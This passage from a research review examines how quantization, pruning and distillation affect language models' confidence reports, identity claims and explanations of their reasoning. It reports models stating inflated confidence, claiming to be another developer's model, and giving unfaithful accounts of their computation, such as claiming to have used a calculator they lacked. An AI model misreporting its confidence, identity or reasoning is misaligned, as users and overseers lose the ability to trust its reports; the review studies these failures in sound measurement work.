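A compressed model that can't report its bit width might still report the effects of compression by expressing less confidence when more of its answers are wrong. Researchers measure a model's confidence in two ways. *Stated confidence* is the certainty a model expresses in words or numbers when asked, as in "Confidence: 85". *Token-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. If a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.95, its token-probability confidence is 95 percent, whatever its stated confidence would be.

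Only stated confidence is a self-report, since a researcher can read the token probabilities without asking the model about itself. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions and found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Most compression studies measure only token probabilities, so they can show that a state the model might report has changed, but not whether its reports have changed.

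### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of answers in bin b that are correct, and conf_b is the average confidence of all answers in that bin.

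Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, and 45 of them (75 percent) are correct. It gives the other 40 with 60 percent confidence, and 26 of them (65 percent) are correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. This model got 71 answers right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had attached "71 percent" to every answer. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones if it compares those two groups instead of altered and sham runs. It is 0.5 for the model that always gives 71 percent and about 0.56 for the model in the example.

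If compression then lowered accuracy from 71 to 60 percent, confidence that tracked the damage would drop by about 11 points on average, and would drop most on the questions that the compressed model had become more likely to get wrong.

### Token probabilities after quantization

An early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024), compared models of up to 13 billion parameters with their 4-bit GPTQ copies. The table shows percentages for four models of about 7 billion parameters on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

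| Model | Confidence in the chosen answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 96.26 → 96.30 | 46.24 → 45.23 |
| OPT | 96.51 → 96.50 | 50.37 → 49.78 |
| Mistral | 96.85 → 96.89 | 61.14 → 59.73 |
| LLaMA | 96.80 → 96.48 | 56.83 → 53.69 |

All four drops in the last column are statistically significant, and Proskurina and colleagues describe them as a loss of confidence in the true answer. A simpler description is that the quantized copies made more mistakes. These models put about 96 percent of the probability on one option, so the correct option gets either nearly all of it or almost none, and its average probability is almost the same as the model's accuracy (61.30 percent for Mistral before quantization). The copies chose wrong options slightly more often and were about as confident as before. Even a stated confidence that matched these token probabilities exactly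 would not have warned a user about the extra mistakes.

The probabilities changed most on questions where the original model had low confidence. Dutta and colleagues similarly found that rounding mainly flips answers with small margins.

Coarser rounding of a smaller model makes the problem much worse. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) applied round-to-nearest quantization to a 0.6-billion-parameter model and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

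| Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.7% | 67.0% | 0.183 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 25.4% | 76.7% | 0.514 | 0.50 |

At 3 bits the model was right about half as often as at 8 bits, yet it was more confident. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, changed less. Between 8 and 4 bits its accuracy fell from 67.0 to 61.8 percent, and its confidence from 91.0 to 90.2. Its 4-bit copy kept some information about reliability. Averaging the copy's probabilities over four orders of the answer options reduced ECE from 0.332 to 0.087 and raised AUROC to about 0.65. This information only appears when someone repeats the question with the options rearranged.

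Other studies found smaller and less consistent effects. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested five models of up to 7 billion parameters on five datasets, using 8-bit and 4-bit copies made with bitsandbytes. The 4-bit copies were usually slightly less confident than the originals, as measured by token probabilities. The largest drop was 13 percent, for Llama 2 7B on a test of recognizing toxic comments, where accuracy fell by 14 percent. Across models and tasks, however, Singh and Sajjad found no consistent relation between confidence and accuracy. Calibration error, measured using bins with equal numbers of answers, tended to fall in Mistral at lower precision and to rise or stay the same in the Qwen models.

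The direction of the change can also differ between two models scored in the same way. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), a study of biomedical classification, found that the 4-bit copy of BioMistral had a lower ECE than the 16-bit version (0.063 against 0.104), while the 4-bit copy of an instruction-tuned model had a slightly higher ECE than its 16-bit version. Mixed results are expected because ECE depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy. If an overconfident model loses confidence but little accuracy, its calibration improves, even if the loss of confidence is a side effect of noise.

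### Confidence by subject area

Average confidence can also hide changes in how informative confidence is about particular subjects. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a llama.cpp format that stores most weights in about 5 bits. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens, so this study also contains no self-reports.

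Cacioli scored four subject areas by AUROC and by *M-ratio*, a measure from research on human metacognition:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. d′ measures task performance, and meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Specifically, meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same relation between confidence and correctness. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as task performance would predict. Dividing by d′ is meant to make easy and hard tasks comparable. Each table cell gives the 5-bit value, then the 16-bit value.

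| Subject | AUROC | meta-d′ | d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710, 0.680 | 0.540, 0.862 | 0.891, 0.559 | 0.606, 1.542 |
| History | 0.669, 0.672 | 0.415, 0.339 | 0.675, 0.722 | 0.615, 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629, 0.668 | 0.497, 0.518 | 0.410, 0.648 | 1.210, 0.798 |
| Science | 0.619, 0.643 | 0.493, 0.663 | 0.365, 0.461 | 1.352, 1.436 |

The four subjects rank in the same order by AUROC at 5 and 16 bits, but Arts ranks last by M-ratio at 5 bits and first at 16.

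Dividing by d′ causes most of this reshuffling. For Arts, meta-d′ is 60 percent higher at 16 bits and d′ is 37 percent lower, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is two and a half times as large. The subjects would keep nearly the same order if they were ranked by meta-d′ alone (rank correlation 0.8).

Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 for the M-ratio rankings, but the values in the table give −0.2. Three subjects move by one rank and Arts moves by three, so the squared differences add up to 12, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(4 × 15). With only four subjects, neither figure is very informative. Arts and History are 0.009 apart at 5 bits, and swapping them would change the correlation to +0.4. The perfect agreement of the AUROC rankings also depends on a small difference, since History and Geography are 0.004 apart at 16 bits.

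M-ratio is also unstable when d′ is low, as Cacioli acknowledges. Science has a d′ of 0.365 at 5 bits. If that estimate were off by 0.1 in either direction, the M-ratio could be anywhere from 1.06 to 1.86. It is also doubtful that d′ measures difficulty here, because at 16 bits Science had the second-highest accuracy of the four subjects but the lowest d′.

The ranking may not be stable even at a fixed precision. According to the paper's introduction, Science ranked last in an earlier test of the same model, with an M-ratio of 0.788. That test used different questions but was also run at Q5_K_M, the format in which Science ranked first in this study. The study is therefore weak evidence that quantization reorganizes a model's confidence. The AUROC values are more informative, and changed by less than 0.04 in every subject.

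### Stated confidence in a quantized model

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) measured both kinds of confidence in Qwen2-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images. The models chose from four options to identify the food in each of 100 photographs, and were asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each photograph was shown undamaged and with six kinds of damage, such as blur or poor light, at three strengths each, making 19 conditions. The table gives averages over the conditions.

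| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies that state a confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of token-probability confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantizing the 2-billion-parameter model made its token probabilities much less informative, but the AUROC of its stated confidence, which was already close to chance, did not fall. The 16-bit model's stated confidence was nearly constant at around 90 percent, close to its actual accuracy. Its stated confidence therefore had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.011, compared with 0.053 for its token probabilities, even though the token probabilities were far better at identifying errors.

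The clearest effect of quantization on the self-reports was that over a third of them disappeared. The 4-bit copy often replied with just the name of a dish and no number, probably because it followed the requested format less reliably. The internal change did alter self-reporting, but this isn't tracking, because a missing number doesn't describe anything about the model.

The missing numbers also complicate the comparison, because the AUROC of 0.61 covers only the replies that included a number and so comes from a different set of answers than the 0.56. Part of the drop from 0.95 to 0.80 could also reflect uncertainty about format. If a model's probability is split between starting with "Answer:" and starting with the name of the dish, the first token of a bare reply will have a low probability even when the model strongly favors one dish. With about 100 photographs per condition and roughly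 90 percent accuracy, each condition contained only about ten errors.

Size affected the results of the two 4-bit models. The larger one always gave a confidence number, and its token probabilities could be used to detect errors almost perfectly, but its stated confidence improved only to 0.69. Ferdous did not run the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so the effect of quantization at that size is unknown.

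### The geometry of stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can be uninformative even when its token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones well. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B.

One linear probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence. A second linear probe predicted the number the model would state when asked only how confident it was. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55 percent of the variation in accuracy and 85 percent of the variation in stated confidence.

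Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between these two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. An activation can therefore move far in the direction that predicts accuracy while hardly moving in the one that predicts stated confidence.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so the two probes are about as unrelated as random directions. Comparing single directions could also miss a connection, because several directions may carry the same information. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each quantity and removed them from the activations. After they removed the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99 percent of its predictive power, while a probe for accuracy kept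 72 to 96 percent after they removed the confidence directions. The separation is therefore strong but not complete.

The cosine also depends on the prompt. When the researchers calculated the directions by subtracting average activations, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. Ferdous also had models do both in one reply, but used different models and a different task.

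Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects the model's stated confidence. In Llama, adding a vector in that direction, a quarter as long as the average activation, raised stated confidence on math problems from 45 to 55 percent. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question. This reduced the ECE of Llama's stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037, so the network had contained information that its unsteered reports did not use.

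Other results suggest that stated confidence carries some information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after the answer explain part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27, which fell to 0.032 or less after a simple conversion of the stated values. A low ECE is weak evidence by itself, since stating the same confidence for every answer can also produce one. Stronger evidence is that stated confidence helped predict when the models would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for another measure of confidence.

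Training can strengthen the connection between stated confidence and accuracy. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model with 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is its stated confidence. If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²,

which is highest when p = q. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Training reduced the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy about the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that it mostly sharpened a weak signal already present in the late layers.

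### What the geometry predicts for compressed models

Miao and Ungar studied no compressed models, but their result suggests that if compression lowers a model's accuracy, its activations may shift along the accuracy direction and change little along the confidence direction. The compressed model would then make more mistakes while stating the same confidence as before.

Rounding could also change stated confidence regardless of whether the quantized copy had become less accurate. It shifts a layer's output by roughly the same vector on every prompt, and any part of that shift along the confidence direction would act like weak steering, raising or lowering stated confidence on all questions. The effect is probably small. If the shift is a tenth as long as the average activation and points in a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space, the part along the confidence direction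 would be about 0.0016 times the length of the activation. At the rate seen in the steering experiment, that would change stated confidence by less than 0.1 points. Real rounding errors are not random and accumulate over many layers, so the true effect could be larger.

A simple experiment would test these predictions. Researchers could ask an original model and its 4-bit copy for their confidence on the same questions, sample many answers to each question, and check whether stated confidence fell most on the questions where accuracy fell most. The data from Ferdous come closest to this test, and they show stated confidence near chance at both precisions, as expected from the geometry. But they cover only one small model and don't include the change in accuracy on each question.

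### Pruned models

No published study appears to have measured stated confidence in a pruned model. The nearest evidence is about token probabilities. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They started with the layers that changed their input least and left the MLP layers in place. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on eight datasets.

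Calibration tended to worsen in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were mostly Qwen3 models, whose calibration improved on sentiment classification. The table gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error (ECE) for three combinations.

| Model and dataset | Original | 8 layers removed | 16 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, science questions (ARC Easy) | 76.3%, 0.094 | 74.2%, 0.107 | 61.4%, 0.199 |
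| Llama 2 7B, yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.7%, 0.029 | 76.5%, 0.071 | 64.6%, 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment of tweets (TweetEval) | 45.7%, 0.195 | 48.4%, 0.205 | 49.0%, 0.076 |

On the science questions, confidence did not fall as much as accuracy. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 lost 13 points of accuracy with almost no change in expected calibration error, so its average confidence must have fallen by a similar amount. Pruning can therefore lower the same model's token-probability confidence in line with its accuracy on one task but not on another.

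A model's confidence can also change while its answers stay the same. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, Llama 2's accuracy was 49.1 percent at nearly every pruning depth, probably because it gave every review the same label, but its ECE at those depths varied between 0.30 and 0.39. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that removing layers can shift the scores behind the probabilities, but not enough to change the answer.

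They did not test the removal of individual weights, which they note may affect calibration differently. Stated confidence may be hard to measure in heavily pruned models, because a model that gets stuck in a loop, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, never reaches the end of its reply, where it would state its confidence.

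## What a distilled model says about itself

A distilled student can repeat a statement that was true of its teacher but is false of the student.

In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math problems by *self-distillation*, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student received only a problem and wrote an answer. The teacher also received a worked solution, and training moved the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. When the researchers later tested the student on other problems, it wrote phrases such as "the given solution", although its prompt contained no solution.

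Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is More Privileged Information Better?* that after similar training, 3.0 percent of answers to training problems and 2.2 percent of answers to new problems referred to a solution or hint that was not in the prompt. The rates fell to 0.5 and 0.4 percent when the teacher saw a structured outline instead of the full solution. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found no increase in such leaks as training went on, so they are not inevitable.

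These phrases describe the prompt, not the network. But a student model can pick up claims about identity or confidence in the same way, because it is trained to match the teacher's outputs whether or not they are true of the student.

### Claims to be another developer's model

If a teacher's answers include "I am Claude, made by Anthropic", a student may learn to say the same. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, measured how often eight well-known models claim to be another developer's model. They used adversarial questions to get past each model's usual answer about its identity, and a second model compared the replies with the facts. Their strict score counts a reply only if the model claims to be another known model.

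DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each made such claims in 25 percent of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious replies. Claude-related replies made up 32 percent of Qwen-Max's false claims. Lee and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of heavy distillation.

Their own comparison of base and instruct models casts doubt on this reading. A base model is trained only to continue text, and an instruct model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant. The table shows strict scores for both.

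| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled than instruct models. But each instruct model starts from the base model's weights, so it has learned from at least as much of another model's text. The further training more likely taught it to answer questions about its identity differently.

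Microsoft's Phi-4 is a similar case. Lee and colleagues report that Microsoft designed it to learn from GPT models, yet it mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer. They infer that Microsoft deliberately prepared training data about the model's identity.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 newer models in 90 or 120 conversations each, again with indirect questions and follow-ups. The models directly claimed a false identity in 0 to 82 percent of their conversations. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. In their false claims, the models mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

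The rate fell sharply between versions of some models, from 61 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent for K2.6, and from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest, but did not test, that the newer versions had stronger identity training. If so, we can infer little from these drops about how much either version learned from other companies' models.

The study included no known teacher-student pair, so it can't show where a false claim came from. A model was also the only judge of the conversations, and a manual check of some verdicts found that the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged or role-played ones.

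### Other sources of a false identity

A model can claim a false identity without being distilled from a teacher. Public web pages contain many answers written by ChatGPT and other assistants, and a model trained on those pages may learn that assistants are usually called ChatGPT. The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation when its Spark model seemed to name OpenAI as its developer.

A model may also invent an answer. Lee and colleagues asked several models who had developed "PersonGPT", a name that models had made up during the tests. Llama, Gemini and GPT invented answers.

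In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models, which they attribute to hallucination. They cite earlier reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed, in Chinese, to be a model made by Baidu. They rule out copying because the confused models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be. This difference is good evidence that no company had simply renamed another's model, but it is weaker evidence against distillation, because a student model can learn from some of a teacher's answers and still write differently most of the time.

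Identity training can stop even a heavily distilled model from making false claims about its identity, as it may have done with Phi-4. A low rate of false claims is therefore weak evidence that a company developed its model independently. A high rate is also weak evidence of distillation.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a teacher an invented name that appears nowhere on the web. If students trained on its answers adopted the name, and students of an otherwise identical teacher did not, the name must have come from the teacher. *Imprinting* (2026) used a similar design to study attitudes to harm. Students that learned a task from a harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B became more harm-avoiding than students of the ordinary version, and students of a harm-accepting version became less so. The results were weaker with a Mistral teacher.

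Even an identity claim that did come from a teacher would not count as tracking, because it would describe a different network.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

A student can also copy a confidence level that is accurate for its teacher but not for itself. Suppose a teacher with a worked solution in its prompt gets 95 percent of problems right and reports 95 percent confidence. A student that reports the same confidence but gets only half of the problems right will be overconfident by 45 percentage points.

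*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-distillation systematically has this effect. The models studied end each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". During training, the student writes an answer from the question alone. The teacher, which also sees extra information such as a correct solution, then computes probabilities for every token of that answer, including the stated confidence. The training loss, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the student for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

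Zhang and colleagues support their argument with three propositions. Let X be the question, Z the teacher's extra information, μ(X) the student's chance of answering correctly and μ_T(X, Z) the teacher's.

**The student can't work out the teacher's chance of success.** If Z carries information about correctness that X does not, no function of the question alone equals μ_T. The best guess, measured by squared error, is μ(X), and it leaves an average error of

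E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)] > 0.

Suppose a hint is equally likely to raise the chance of success to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. Someone who can't see the hint does best by guessing 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.16. This error does not by itself imply overconfidence, because 0.5 is also the true success rate without the hint.

**The teacher is more certain than the student.** Entropy, written H, measures how widely a model's probability is spread over possible answers A. Seeing Z reduces it by the mutual information I:

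E[H(A | X, Z)] = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X).

Zhang and colleagues infer that matching such a teacher makes the student's probabilities artificially sharp. But the formula covers only the teacher, and the student's probabilities are not always sharp. Suppose the student cannot distinguish two problems, but the solutions lead the teacher to give 99 percent to option A on one and to option B on the other. The student's average loss is lowest if it gives each option 50 percent, which is much less sharp than the teacher's probabilities.

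*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under the ordinary, forward divergence, the best student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the information the teacher might have seen. This average is at least as uncertain as the teacher typically is. Zhao and colleagues found slightly higher entropy after self-distillation in all three model sizes they tested. They trained with a version of the forward divergence and measured entropy only on correct answers to math problems, so their result doesn't settle what happens with the reverse divergence.

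**Helpful information makes the teacher's success rate too high a target.** If the extra information improves the teacher's chances on at least some questions and on average hurts them on none, then

E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0.

This follows almost directly from the assumption. How much it matters depends on whether the student adopts the teacher's confidence. That is easy if the teacher always states a number near 1, because the student can then match the teacher without knowing anything about the question, unlike in the example with options A and B.

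### Confidence rises, but the gap shrinks

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods of self-distillation. In SDFT the teacher receives an expert demonstration, and in SDPO it receives one of the model's own successful attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on science questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 |
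| After SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 |
| After SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 |

SDFT raised the model's confidence by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1, so the model became less overconfident on average. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, overconfidence fell in all eight comparisons, which cover two models, two tasks and both methods, although some of the reductions are tiny. They nevertheless write that distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

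The rise in confidence also has two possible causes, which averages can't separate. A model that becomes more accurate should become more confident, so some increase would be justified even without a teacher to imitate. Under the argument about privileged information, confidence should also rise because the student moves toward a teacher that is nearly always sure.

Another result suggests that overconfidence doesn't require a teacher with access to the answer. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, uses no such teacher, yet it left a larger expected calibration error than SDPO did in three of the four combinations of model and task.

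The study better supports a narrower claim, that distillation does not bring stated confidence into line with accuracy. After SDFT, average confidence was close to 100 percent in Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On a tool-use task, SDFT also made Qwen3-8B's confidence much less informative. The chance that a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40 percent to 8.5 percent. This measure counts ties as failures, and a model that nearly always gives the same number produces many ties. But on science questions the measure rose from about 31 to 39 percent, so the loss was not general.

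These results all come from teachers with extra information. Less is known about ordinary teachers, which see the same question as their students but may be more capable. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's corrections can reduce overconfidence in individual tokens and lower calibration error. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a student need not inherit its teacher's calibration, and found that this was still largely untested for smaller models that act as agents.

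### Replacing the teacher's confidence

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the teacher's guidance on the answer but not its confidence. The student first attempts a question several times without extra information, and a program checks each attempt. If three of eight attempts are correct, the new confidence is 0.375. The researchers replace the confidence value in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt with this number, then run the usual distillation.

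The table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. A negative number means that the model was underconfident.

| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDFT with remedy | SDPO | SDPO with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 58.7 | 48.1 | −11.8 | 12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.4 | 32.0 | −0.7 | 31.1 | −5.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, science | 49.3 | 43.0 | 8.1 | 31.9 | 22.7 |
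| OLMo 3 7B, tool use | 36.7 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 |

The remedy brought confidence closer to accuracy in every case, with little or no loss of accuracy. It overcorrected for Qwen3-8B on science questions, where the model was right 50.0 percent of the time but its stated confidence averaged 38.2 percent. This may be because some of the success rates came from earlier in training, when the student was less accurate.

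Part of the improvement carried over to a new subject. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and tested it on chemistry, its expected calibration error was 0.599 after ordinary SDFT and 0.358 with the remedy.

The comparison also shows that the model's stated confidence depends only weakly on its accuracy. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B answered about half the science questions correctly with or without the remedy, but its average confidence was 97 percent in one case and 38 percent in the other. The difference came from the numbers in its training data.

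### Which source the student resembles

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared several sources for those numbers. They had a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, answer trivia questions 20 times each and overwrote the confidence it stated. They then trained the base version of the same model on the edited answers. The confidence came from one of four sources:

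- The original model's own stated confidence, left unchanged.
- The share of its sampled answers to the question that were correct.
- The share of its sampled answers that agreed with the answer in hand, correct or not.
- A linear probe that estimated the chance of a correct answer from the model's activations just before it answered.

Each student came to resemble the source it learned from. Xi and colleagues looked at the quarter of answers on which the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's estimate. On these answers, the student trained on probe scores differed from the probe by at most 0.16 on average, compared with 0.59 for the student trained on the original model's own words.

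The table shows the expected calibration error of stated confidence on TriviaQA, which was used in training, and on three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no new training | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Its own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of samples that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Share of samples that agreed | 0.063 | 0.236 |
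| Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The four students were about equally accurate, so the differences in calibration come from their confidence. A student trained on the original model's words inherited nearly all of that model's miscalibration.

The probe produced a better student than the share of correct samples did, which is surprising because the share of correct samples estimated the original model's accuracy more closely. To find out why, Xi and colleagues built a hybrid that kept the probe's ranking of the training answers but took its values from the measured success rates. The calibration error on the other sets fell to 0.145, so the ranking accounted for about 70 percent of the probe's advantage.

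They suggest that a student can learn the probe's ranking because that ranking reflects information in the model's activations. A measured success rate also varies for reasons the activations don't encode, and the student can only memorize that variation for each training question. This may limit Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which also uses measured success rates, though with a different training method and different tasks.

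A student trained on probe scores may not be reporting on its own state. It may have learned which kinds of question the original model tends to get wrong. Giving every answer to a question the same average probe score worked even better on the other sets, with an error of 0.099, so the student mostly needed a rating of the question. Nobody altered the student's internal state to see whether its stated confidence would change. In a separate multiple-choice test, both the probe and the student also stayed confident when the model consistently chose the same wrong answer.

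The students could safely use the teacher's confidence scores because their answers were about as accurate as the teacher's. A much smaller student would probably answer fewer questions correctly, so the same confidence would be too high.

### Training only on successes

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often it would be right, and registered the analysis plan in advance. The model answered each training question ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. The plan limited training to questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers.

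The planned experiment failed. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which is close to chance, and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, so almost every remaining example trained the model to say 95 percent. This resembles the problem with a teacher that is always given a helpful solution, because in both cases little in the training data teaches the student to express doubt.

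Cacioli then removed the filter, a step that was not in the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A model trained on the same answers with the confidence numbers shuffled scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each number to the right question. The model trained on the unshuffled numbers reported almost only two confidence values, 95 percent and 5 percent. It was right on 77.1 percent of the answers it rated at 95 percent and 22.3 percent of those it rated at 5 percent, so its reports separate likely successes from likely failures but are too extreme. Its accuracy again dropped by about 7.5 points, so the training had changed its answers as well as its confidence reports.

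### The missing comparison of teacher and student

No published study appears to compare what a teacher and its student report about their internal states. Reports of identity concern a fixed fact, and the confidence experiments compare reports with accuracy or another estimate of accuracy. Neither shows whether a student that learns its teacher's way of describing internal states can apply it to its own.

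Numerical precision would make a good test. The models that Izawa and colleagues trained can report their bit width almost perfectly for familiar rounding methods, so one of them could serve as the teacher. It would answer questions about its precision while running at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and a student kept at 16 bits throughout training would learn from the text of these answers. Researchers would then quantize the student to 8 and 4 bits and ask it the same questions.

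A student that had learned only the teacher's words would give the three answers in about the same proportions whatever its own precision. If its answers matched its own precision, it would have connected the words to its own state. The first result is more likely because the student's precision never varied during training, so it could not help the student predict the teacher's answers.

A second student could train at the same precision as the teacher in each example, so that every statement it copied was also true of itself. This student might learn to detect the effects of rounding in itself. Testing both students on unfamiliar rounding methods, along with a third student trained on shuffled answers, would show whether distillation can transfer the ability to report on rounding or only the teacher's reports.

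## Explanations of reasoning given by quantized models

When asked for the sum of 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got there, it says it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as taught in school. Researchers at Anthropic traced the actual computation in a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while a parallel path works out only the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95 without the carrying step that the model described.

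The Anthropic researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by forming whatever circuits produced right answers. The explanation therefore lacks *faithfulness*, which is agreement between a model's account of its behavior and what caused that behavior.

If quantization damaged the estimating path and the quantized model came to rely on another circuit, an explanation that tracked the change would have to differ from the original model's. The schoolbook account would stay the same whichever circuit produced the answer. The researchers also deliberately changed the mechanism in a case where the model completes the year in a journal citation. The same last-digit circuit helps it arrive at 1995, but when they replaced the activations for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the model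 answered 1998. An explanation that tracked this change would have to mention two numbers ending in 9.

A model's written reasoning can be faithful on one problem and not on another. One model's reasoning about the square root of 0.64 matched its traced computation, but for the cosine of 23423 it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. To learn how compression affects faithfulness, researchers therefore need to test many questions, using methods that don't require tracing each answer.

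### Three tests of faithfulness

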